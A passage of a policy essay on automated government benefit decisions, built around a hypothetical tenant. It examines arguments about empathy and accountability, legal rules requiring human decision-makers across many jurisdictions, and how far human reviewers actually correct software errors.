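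Ponce Solé argues that software with fixed rules cannot do this because it settles in advance what the law left open. Statistical models, in his view, lack empathy and cannot perform abduction, which means forming a plausible explanation of what one observes. He thinks the two are connected, since explaining what people do requires taking their point of view. An official who wonders why Ms Laine never mentioned hardship might picture her filling in the form and realise that it had no box for hardship. Given the present state of the technology, Ponce Solé therefore accepts full automation only for rule-bound decisions, and would let software support officials in discretionary ones.

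Ponce Solé's lecture slides, *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, take their definition of abduction from an AI textbook, whose examples are a software agent that works out why a light is off and a tutoring program that explains a student's wrong answer. Language models now routinely make this sort of inference when people use them to look for the fault in a program or to suggest an illness that would account for a patient's symptoms. Given Ms Laine's file, such a model could generate a question about whether the form had anywhere for her to mention the medicine.

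Models can also work out what people feel, at least in tests. In a 2025 study, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56 per cent for people who had taken the same tests. This is rational empathy, and it does not show that the models feel anything. Ponce Solé accepts that AI can imitate empathy, but compares this to what a psychopath does.

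Ponce Solé cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio to show that feeling matters. Damasio described patients whose brain injuries had dulled their emotions. They did well on tests of reasoning but made disastrous choices in their own lives. That is evidence about how human brains decide, and a system built differently may not need emotions to decide well. The patients also lacked feelings about their own futures, which is different from lacking sympathy for an applicant. These objections don't affect two of Ponce Solé's demands, because neither depends on what machines can feel. He asks that officials not let software close off a choice that the law left open, and that someone hear the applicant and respond to what she says.

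Coglianese, in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, shares the worry that an automated state could lack feeling. He would have software make the decisions, including difficult ones about disability benefits, and have people listen to those affected. He doubts that human hearings produce accurate results. According to one study, whose findings the agency disputed, judges in a single American social security office granted from less than 10 per cent to over 90 per cent of claims, depending on the judge.

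American courts decide how much procedure the state owes someone by weighing her interest in the outcome, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Software should do well on error and cost, but the test does not consider whether anyone listened to her. Coglianese therefore suggests that courts define a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. He repeats the proposal in The Regulatory Review's *Building Empathy Into an Automated State*.

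He expects automation to free the necessary time. By one estimate, American federal employees spend less than an hour a week communicating with anyone outside their agencies. If Ms Laine's city spends six minutes on each of its 100,000 claims, software could save 10,000 hours. If 5,000 tenants have circumstances that the form cannot capture, staff could spend two hours with each of them. But the city might prefer to save the wages. Michigan's agency eliminated more than 400 jobs with MiDAS in place.

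A bigger problem is that listening may change nothing. If a sympathetic employee hears about Ms Laine's medicine and the refusal stands, the office is still an accountability sink, however polite the employee is. Coglianese accepts that an official should sometimes override the software. To keep exceptions rare, he suggests that the software estimate its confidence in each result, and that officials make exceptions only where confidence is low. This would not help Ms Laine, because a program that compares 1,560 with 1,500 would report high confidence, even though the comparison leaves out her hardship.

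The city could instead let the listener add the medicine to the file and require a new decision under the hardship clause. Ponce Solé and Coglianese would then disagree only about who makes that decision. Tasioulas gives a good reason to leave it to a person, which is that somebody should answer to Ms Laine for the result, and this matters more than whether that person also feels for her.

### Sympathy that nobody feels

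The listener might also be software. In four experiments published in 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht tested how compassionate people find replies written by AI. The 556 participants read descriptions of personal experiences and compared written responses to those experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of human responders, including trained crisis workers, even when they knew who had written each reply. However, the participants were rating replies to other people, not to themselves.

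In nine studies, also published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues had 6,282 participants read responses to their own emotional situations. AI had written the responses, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. People found a response more empathic and supportive if they believed it came from a human, and less so if they suspected that the human had used AI. The difference came mainly from responses that expressed shared feeling and care. Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Inzlicht state their finding in the title of their paper, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

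People seem to accept a machine's understanding more easily than its claim to share their feelings. Anat Perry, who worked on the nine studies, had argued in 2023 that human empathy is valuable partly because a person has limited time and attention and chooses to give some of it to someone else, a choice that a program does not make.

Many official letters also fail this test. Ranchordás's example of empathic language is a letter in which an authority said it was "certainly sympathetic and understanding of your desire to relocate". If a clerk pasted that sentence into every refusal, nobody felt the sympathy it expressed. Beck and Ranchordás also cite research on how public employees suppress their own emotions to display others.

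An automated message can still be useful to Ms Laine if it is true. "We have recorded the cost of your son's medicine, and an official will consider it by Friday" helps her whether a person or a machine wrote it. But "We feel for you" is false if nobody does, and a city that let her think a person had written it would be deceiving her. Ranchordás warns that systems built to imitate feeling could manipulate both citizens and officials. The replies in the experiments also did not come from an authority that had just refused the participants money, as a public office may have done. People in that position might find warm words insulting even from a human.

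### Impartiality

Weber's ideal official works without regard for persons because earlier rulers had given their sympathy to those they favoured. A 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues suggests that he was right to worry about sympathy. Participants heard an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment to make her more comfortable. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. The researchers had invented all the children. About a third of the participants asked to stay objective moved Sheri up the list, compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. Public officials make similar decisions about real waiting lists.

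The other children lost out because nobody had heard from them. In a benefits office, tenants who write badly, speak the language poorly or lose their temper would be at a similar disadvantage. Ranchordás reports a concern that officials may show empathy only to people who share their identity, and cites research which found that an official's empathy often depends on the citizen's attitude towards them. She also cites a study in which American judges with daughters voted in a more feminist way on gender issues than judges who had only sons. Even if one welcomes those votes, the outcome of a case should not depend on whether the judge has a daughter.

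Beck and Ranchordas add that pity can lead officials to decide for people what is good for them, that listening to distress all day wears staff out, and that attention to a single case can hide a fault in the system. For example, a caseworker who quietly pays Ms Laine helps her, but the form still has no hardship box.

These are strong objections to letting sympathy settle a case, but they do not justify ignorance of people's circumstances. Weber wanted officials to keep love and hatred out of their work, not relevant facts. An office cannot treat two tenants with equal medical costs alike unless it knows about both. It can ask every applicant the same questions and help those who struggle to answer, so that a well-written letter counts for less. Feeling may still be useful, because an official upset by Ms Laine's story may check the other refusals for people whose circumstances the form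 also left out.

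## Where the law requires a human decision-maker

An official can understand Ms Laine's situation and help her only by reading her file, and whether the city must have someone read it depends on the country. Lawmakers have based this requirement on three features of a decision: whether the law leaves room for choice, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether software decides alone using personal data.

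### Bans, second looks and objections

The requirement also varies in strength. Under a ban on full automation, an official has to decide every claim before the letter goes out, including the claims of tenants who would never complain. Under a right to human intervention, the software can decide first, and an official steps in if the claimant asks. A right to contest obliges the authority to consider an objection, but not necessarily through a human official. If Ms Laine disputed her income figure, the city could deal with her objection by correcting the figure and running the program again, without anyone reading about the medicine. Laws therefore often combine a right to contest with a right to human intervention.

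Suppose software would refuse 10,000 tenants a year, and city officials have 1,700 hours to review these cases. If the law bans fully automated refusals, officials can spend about ten minutes on each case. If they review cases only on request and 500 tenants ask, each of those tenants gets more than three hours and the other 9,500 get nothing. A ban is better for tenants who don't know they have been wronged, provided that an official can spot the problem in ten minutes.

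### Discretion

The constitution of the German state of Bremen has stated since 1947 that "man outranks technology and machines", but the rule that applies in practice is more modest. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in effect since 2017, lets software issue a decision by itself only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation" (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An authority has such a margin when courts largely accept its judgement on whether the facts fit a vague term, as they do with examination grades.

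Under the first condition, lawmakers choose which procedures are suitable for automation, not the office that would save on wages, and they have chosen few. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) gives broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as the practical examples under this provision.

Some decisions that take judgement fall outside the second condition. German courts fully review how officials apply some vague terms, such as "prevailing public interest". Legally, these decisions have one right answer and involve no discretion, although a simple program could not find that answer. Some scholars would read section 35a as excluding these decisions from automation too, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for that in the provision's history.

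Discretion can also disappear when an authority binds itself with internal guidelines or when the facts leave only one lawful choice. Software may then be allowed to decide. For example, a city could write a guideline under which medical costs above 400 euros a month count as hardship and lower costs do not. Deciding Ms Laine's case would then require only comparing her 300 euros a month with the 400-euro threshold, not assessing her circumstances, and the city might argue that the law no longer required an official. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call self-imposed guidelines a borderline case.

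The consequences of breaking the rule are uncertain. According to the same chapter, scholars tend to think that a decision automated without the necessary legal basis is unlawful but not void, and that a court may even disregard the flaw as procedural. If software exercised discretion that the law reserved for an official, the flaw is more serious and the decision could be void.

Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022, by contrast, does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation. Authorities must regularly check that their algorithms are appropriate and objective, and must offer advice, information and hearings offline, with contact details that are easy to find. This resembles Coglianese's proposal to let software decide and have people listen.

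Since 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to automate a matter only if nothing in it calls for case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. An official could therefore read about the medicine and record that it amounts to hardship, and software could calculate the payment and send the letter. As a rule, the person must also be able to ask for reconsideration free of charge, and software may not decide that request. This safeguard does not apply where the authority grants what the applicant asked for and nobody else is affected. These conditions apply in addition to the duties that make named officials answer for the system.

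Scholars in Spain and Italy use the term "reserve of humanity" for the idea that certain decisions belong to human officials. Its main advocate, Ponce Solé, uses it in *The European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence* to discuss how far people must limit and supervise AI in discretionary decisions. Spanish legislation supports the doctrine only in part. Law 40/2015, the general statute on public bodies, does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation, but it requires an authority to name in advance the body responsible for specifying, programming, supervising and auditing the system, and the body that answers for it in an appeal. A stricter Catalan law of 2010 allows automation only where a program can apply objective criteria. The Spanish government's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights (2021) reserves discretionary decisions for people unless legislation provides otherwise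 with suitable guarantees.

Italian judges did more to develop the doctrine. In 2016 the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and it posted some to distant provinces although they had asked for places nearer home. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, welcomed automation for routine decisions that involve no discretion, but required that people be able to learn how the algorithm works and that courts be able to review it. In December 2019 the court saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, but held that an algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision and that a person must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. It also required that the algorithm not discriminate.

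Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, similarly allows public bodies to use AI to support their decisions, but a person keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the outcome. Only judges may interpret the law, assess the evidence and rule on a case. The requirement for public bodies applies whenever they use AI in reaching a decision, even if the decision involves no discretion. It does not cover ordinary if/then programs, because the law uses the European Union's definition of AI, which excludes them.

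Sweden has no comparable requirement. Its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows decisions to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. Local councils had to wait until 2022 to automate theirs, because the law on local government had allowed them to delegate decisions only to people. A Swedish authority must still investigate each case properly and, as a rule, give reasons. If it ignored a hardship clause, it would break the law whether or not an official made the decision.

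### Severity

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 for federal departments, bases the need for a human decision-maker on how much harm a decision could do. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire, and the score places the system on one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with little or no impact, level II those with moderate effects that are probably short-lived and reversible, level III those with serious effects that are hard to reverse, and level IV those with very serious, permanent effects. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

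The score also depends on what the department does to reduce the risk. A system with a raw score between 51 and 75 per cent is at level III. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for precautions, such as consulting experts and checking its data, it may deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. A system that scored 58 per cent would then fall to level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the decision. Good precautions should make mistakes rarer, but they do not reduce the harm to someone who still loses her home because of one.

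The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out a list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also covers many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Article 14 requires the makers of such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to

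- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

The public body that uses the system must give this task to people with the necessary training and authority. But Article 14 does not require anyone to decide individual claims. A supervisor who monitors the overall figures and can stop the software might satisfy it without opening Ms Laine's file. The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

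No benefits office has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for the listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay to a wish to have technical standards and guidelines ready first. The original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use into compliance.

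The act also leaves out some of the most damaging software. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt ran on such a program, so Article 14 probably would not have applied to it.

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace the 2024 memorandum M-24-10. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing, suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review for people who want to appeal. M-25-21 dropped the earlier memorandum's instructions to notify people harmed by such decisions and, where practicable, to let them opt out of AI in favour of a person. An agency's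 chief AI officer can waive the remaining practices, and an applicant cannot sue under the memorandum because it is an instruction to agencies.

### Full automation with personal data

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing of their data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, such as the refusal of a social benefit. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces this rule back to a French law of 1978 that prohibited courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

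European data protection authorities read the "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, although the wording could also mean that people have to object. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or legislation authorises the decision. Under the first two, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

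A benefits office has no contract with Ms Laine, and she can hardly refuse consent freely when she needs the money, so the office will usually rely on legislation to authorise an automated decision. Article 22 requires only that this legislation contain "suitable measures" to protect her. The European ban therefore mainly means that national parliaments must legislate before public authorities automate such decisions, and each parliament decides how much human involvement to require.

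In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU extended the article to some cases in which a person formally decides. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that SCHUFA's score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a score that a vendor supplied to Ms Laine's city could count as the decision even if a caseworker signed the letter. A commentator whom Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite objects that this makes protection less certain, because it is easier to prove whether a person took part than how strongly a score influenced her.

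In February 2025 the court also held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person. This requirement comes close to what Cox calls an "aligned" explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit that claim to an authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace the right in Article 22 with a list of situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. An organisation could also call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The original Article 22 therefore still applies. The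 new wording on contracts would matter more to banks than to benefits offices, which would still rely on legislation.

In 2018, France used the exception for legislation to let authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone, and the Constitutional Council approved this in June because of the safeguards. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, explain how it worked in their case. It must not give the algorithm sensitive data, such as health information. Anyone can ask the authority to reconsider, and it must not decide that request by algorithm alone.

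The Council also required French authorities, as they still are today, to control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it was applied to her. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Matthias had such machines in mind when he described the responsibility gap. Under the ruling, an authority could still train a model, stop it from learning further and approve the result, but it would have to explain the model's decisions in detail, which is hard for large models.

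The United Kingdom kept the European rule after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR took effect. The government's summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, calls the new rules "a more permissive framework". Inside Privacy quotes the data protection regulator as describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

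Under the new articles, published as *Rights of the data subject*, an organisation may generally let software make significant decisions alone. It must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old ban still applies, in a narrower form, to decisions based on health data and other sensitive information. Software may make these decisions alone only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law requires the decision and there is a substantial public interest.

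A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which cases do or do not meet this test. A future government could therefore remove a type of decision from the safeguards without changing how those decisions are made. The regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance in March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the ICO's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

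The British safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so an applicant loses them when an official considers an AI recommendation before deciding. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) looks for protection in older case law. In the 1970s, a British education minister ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a school reform because he doubted that the council could select grammar-school pupils in time without the teachers' help. The judges found that he had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether it could. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI system must likewise find out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

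A duty to make reasonable inquiries would give officials a reason to ask how often the software is wrong before they trust it. The duty is weak, however, because a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. It also protects an applicant only if she, or someone acting for her, can bring a case.

### Two courts on automated decisions

An Australian case shows that requiring a human mind to make the decision can hurt the citizen. In December 2014 a tax official entered some details into a computer, which produced a letter to a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, offering to settle his tax debt for a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the tax office then demanded more interest, arguing that the official had never decided to waive it and had not read the letter before it went out.

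In 2018 the Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so there was no decision and Mr Pintarich could not rely on the letter. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, warning that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with the way agencies now work. Under the majority's test, a refusal that software issues on its own might not be a decision either, and it would then be unclear what the applicant could appeal against.

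Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of a senior official. This gives people a decision to appeal against, but the official has not considered their case. The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, which the government accepted and put out for consultation in November 2024. A separate change to the Privacy Act, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, requires disclosure of automated decisions but gives no one a right to a human decision. Agencies and companies will have to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help to make, with personal information.

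South African judges have examined a much larger automated system. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to about 8 million people (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). New rules in April 2022 lowered the income limit and made people apply online, and approved applications fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million within a month. Software checked applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. It counted any deposit as income, including money held for somebody else. People who appealed could not submit new evidence.

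The High Court ruled against the government in January 2025 in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The judge found that the databases were out of date and that the fully automated bank check was unfair and unreasonable. He struck down the rules that provided for both checks. He also defined income as regular money from work, business or investments, and ordered the government to accept applications at its offices and new evidence on appeal.

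He did not order that a person decide each claim. He also objected that officials could choose freely between the databases and the bank records when the two conflicted, so he was not calling for more human discretion. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley draws a similar lesson in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). He accepts that automated decisions can be lawful but wants someone to monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements.

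The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, a judge asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The organisations that brought the case said that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 per cent of the time and that 99 per cent of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If a third of refusals were wrong, far more than 1 per cent of appeals should have succeeded if the process worked. An appeal that excludes new evidence mostly repeats the first decision, so the right to contest a refusal gave applicants little protection. The Supreme Court of Appeal had not given judgment by 25 November.

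### Ms Laine's claim under four laws

The table shows the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Discretion or margin of appreciation | An official decides | In force since 2017 |
| Finland, Administrative Procedure Act | Need for case-by-case judgement | An official makes that judgement | In force since 2023 |
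| Sweden, Administrative Procedure Act | None | No official needed | In force since 2018 |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Use of AI in a public decision | A person decides and is responsible | In force since 2025 |
| Canada, federal directive | Impact level III or IV | A person makes the final decision | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk list | Someone can monitor, override and stop the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
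| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI | Oversight, and human review of appeals where appropriate | In force for federal agencies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effect | Ban with exceptions | In force, changes under negotiation |
| France, law of 2018 | Solely automated administrative decision | Explanation, and a person involved in any reconsideration | In force |
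| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated decision with significant effect | Human intervention on request, and a partial ban for sensitive data | In force since 5 February 2026 |

Suppose the city's software compares Ms Laine's income with the limit and refuses her, and the form still has no box for hardship.

In Germany, housing benefit falls under the social code, which lets software decide unless something about the case gives officials a reason to handle it. Section 35a would seem to protect her better, since the hardship clause gives the city discretion, but the social code's own rule applies instead. Under that rule, the city must also take account of relevant facts that she provides and that the automated procedure would miss. An official should therefore look at her claim if she mentions the medicine in a letter, but if she says nothing because nobody asked, the city can argue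 that it had no reason to involve anyone. German tax returns have a field where taxpayers can ask for an official to examine something. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that the other two codes do not specify how to make such a request.

Canada's directive would apply only if the benefit were federal. The department would have to judge how serious and lasting the harm from a wrong refusal is. Most refused tenants could receive the missed payments later, which suggests level II, where software may decide alone. Some would be evicted before then, which suggests level III. The department scores the whole system, so the level would be the same for Ms Laine as for a tenant with rich parents. At level III an official would have to make every final decision, even on applicants who earn twice the limit and have no unusual costs.

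A British council could send Ms Laine the refusal and have a person review it only if she asked. She would be entitled to know that software had made the decision and to have a person look at her case, and she could then explain about her son. But if the council changed its form to ask about medical costs, the software would be using health data, and the stricter rule would apply. The council would then need either her explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest. A rule meant to protect sensitive information therefore gives the council a reason not to ask about the medical costs that Ms Laine needs to report.

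In Sweden, the city could refuse her without involving an official. It would still have to investigate the claim and consider the clause, and she could appeal on the ground that it had done neither. A Swedish court might well agree with her without finding that an official should have been involved earlier. Article 22 of the GDPR also applies in Sweden, but it leaves the choice of safeguards largely to Swedish legislation.

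None of these laws guarantees that a person will look at Ms Laine's claim before the refusal arrives. She has the best chance if she knows that her son's medicine matters and mentions it without being asked.

### Where a person is optional

All these legal systems let software decide alone when a clear rule settles the outcome and legislation permits automation. This usually applies to large sums as well as small ones, as German tax assessments show. The Italian law on AI does not prevent authorities from using a program that only compares an income with a limit. There is also little reason to require an official when the authority gives an applicant everything she asked for and nobody else loses.

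In decision support, an official is already involved, so it is harder to say when a person is optional. German law has few barriers to decision-support systems, and the British safeguards do not apply once the official's involvement is meaningful. An authority can therefore often avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a person, without having to show that the person improves anything.

### Do the triggers fit the reasons?

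The discretion trigger fits the best argument for human officials, that somebody should weigh what the law left open and answer to Ms Laine for the result. Lawmakers did not always adopt it for that reason. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one interpretation that the German legislature wanted to limit automation to cases that computers could handle easily and courts could fully review. That reason weakens as computers improve, but better software doesn't justify relaxing the rule if its purpose is to have someone answer for the decision. The German tax and social codes are worded more loosely, and lawyers already expect authorities to automate more under them as technology advances.

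Requiring a human decision-maker only where officials have discretion sometimes misses judgements made elsewhere. The income limit gives officials no discretion, but somebody still had to decide whether a one-off insurance payment counts as "income". A programmer may have made that decision for every tenant, and section 35a would not have prevented this.

A different argument supports requiring a human decision based on severity. Susienka thinks that a person who faces a grave loss deserves a decision from someone who understands what that loss means, and a high impact level is a reasonable sign that a loss could be grave. But requiring a human decision in severe cases would have changed nothing in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, where officials and judges were already making the decisions.

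The trigger of full automation has the weakest connection to the moral arguments, because it depends on whether a person took part, not on what she could do for the applicant. The city can satisfy the rule with an official who has no discretion, and the rule can apply to a small payment as long as the legal effect is clear. It makes more sense as a way to guarantee an appeal, which respondents in Horvath's experiments valued far more than an official's share in the decision. A right to human intervention is often enough for that purpose, though it doesn't help tenants who never ask. The British reform is less of a loss than it looks if people hear about the right and the person who responds can change the outcome.

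A legislature could combine the conditions by requiring an official to decide when the law leaves a real choice and a mistake could make someone lose her home. An official would then decide Ms Laine's hardship claim, and software would apply the income limit. But this rule would not help if the city never learned of a tenant's hardship because the form had no question about it. Spain requires an authority to name the body responsible for a system's specifications, and Finland requires it to record who approved the rules. Those duties come closest to covering the designer who left the hardship box off the form.

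## Whether human reviewers correct automated decisions

Most of the laws that might let Ms Laine reach a person assume that this person will notice the software's mistakes. Suppose her city goes further than any of them requires and has a caseworker check every refusal before it goes out. This improves accuracy for tenants only if the caseworker corrects more mistakes than she makes.

### Real involvement and token gestures

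In their 2018 guidance on the GDPR, European data protection authorities asked for human oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The British regulator added in 2020 that a decision can still count as solely automated if somebody has merely "rubberstamped" it.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 official texts from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and only seven require human involvement to be meaningful. Under those seven, the reviewer must understand how the software works, weigh all the relevant information, and be able to disagree with the software. None of the seven explains how to tell whether a particular review is good enough.

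The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers with enough knowledge and independence to form their own view. Crick (2026) adds in *Human rights in the loop* that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have. The caseworker who approves refusals in batches of two hundred has the legal power to pay Ms Laine, but neither the time nor the information to use it. The caseworker's office could make the review meaningless without changing the software, by enlarging the batch or by questioning every caseworker who departs from a recommendation.

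A court can also examine how much the software's output determines the result. The EU Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's credit scores can count as decisions, because excluding them would have left a gap in people's protection. The bank could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have denied making a decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local-government technology office, instead describes profiling as, strictly speaking, the stage before a decision, which would mean that the scores never count as decisions.

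Because of the ruling, it matters how often officials depart from a score. A city whose caseworkers approve 199 of every 200 recommendations would struggle to argue that the recommendation was only one factor among many. But a high approval rate does not prove that caseworkers defer to the software, since careful reviewers would also approve most recommendations if the software were good.

Under the Tameside duty in English law, as Samiul Huq reads it, the more heavily an official will rely on software, the more she must first find out about its reliability. The Court of Appeal held in 2019 that good information also matters more when the law gives an authority wide discretion. An official who refuses someone under a hardship clause should therefore at least know whether the software's output takes hardship into account.

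Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the courts' lenient test is strict enough for this and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq thinks the existing test is enough, because a system's reliability becomes central once an official depends on it. Craig's approach would probably protect Ms Laine better, because under the existing test the city could argue that a reasonable authority would have been satisfied with the vendor's own test results.

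### Nine jobs for one person

Lawmakers who require a human reviewer seldom specify the reviewer's purpose. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles a reviewer might fill in *Humans in the Loop*. The table's right-hand column adds the value each role mainly serves.

| Role | What the person does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes factual errors, results that don't fit the case, and bias | Accuracy |
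| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it breaks down | Accuracy |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | Accountability |
| Dignitary | Shows the applicant respect as a person | Dignity |
| Accountability | Bears legal or moral responsibility | Accountability |
| Stand-in | Proves that the authority has done something about the risks | None directly |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Accuracy, if the delay allows time to stop a mistake |
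| Warm body | Keeps a job that would otherwise disappear | None directly |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | Dignity |

One reviewer can fill several roles, but the roles require different working conditions. A reviewer who corrects errors needs to see the evidence and learn from many similar cases. A reviewer whose role is to show respect to the person affected needs time with that person, but may have no power over the result. If a statute requires only "human involvement", an office can choose the cheapest role, a stand-in whose presence shows that a human was involved. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers already fill this role. An office can also hold a reviewer responsible for decisions she has no real control over, which makes her a "moral crumple zone".

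Policymakers who add a human reviewer to an automated system expect to combine the person's flexibility with the machine's consistency, but they may get human slowness and machine rigidity instead. This mistake has been called the MABA-MABA trap, after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff took steps that uncovered the reactor core. This looked like human error, but an instrument had shown an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core. The caseworker's screen has a similar fault, because it shows Ms Laine's income but has no place for her son's medicine.

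### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose the software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer looks at every decision, catches a share *c* of the errors, and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct results. The final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The error rate after review includes both the mistakes the reviewer misses and the mistakes she adds. If the software decides 100,000 claims and gets 2 per cent wrong, it makes 2,000 mistakes. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves 1,000. If she also overturns 1 per cent of the 98,000 correct decisions, she adds 980 mistakes, and the error rate falls only to 1.98 per cent, a net reduction of 20 mistakes after reading 100,000 files. If she overturns 2 per cent of the correct decisions, the error rate rises to 2.96 per cent, and the city would have made fewer mistakes without her.

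She breaks even when *w* equals ec/(1 − e). The table shows this limit for a reviewer who catches half of all errors.

| Software's error rate | Share of correct results she can wrongly overturn before she does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 1.02% |
| 0.2% | 0.10% |

A reviewer has to be more careful as the software improves, and her job becomes more tedious. At an error rate of 2 per cent, she would find about four mistakes in a batch of two hundred decisions. At 0.2 per cent, she would have to read two and a half batches on average to find one. People are bad at staying alert for rare events, and those who seldom decide cases themselves gradually lose the skill. On accuracy alone, the case for checking every decision therefore weakens as the technology advances, but this does not affect the case for having someone answer to the applicant.

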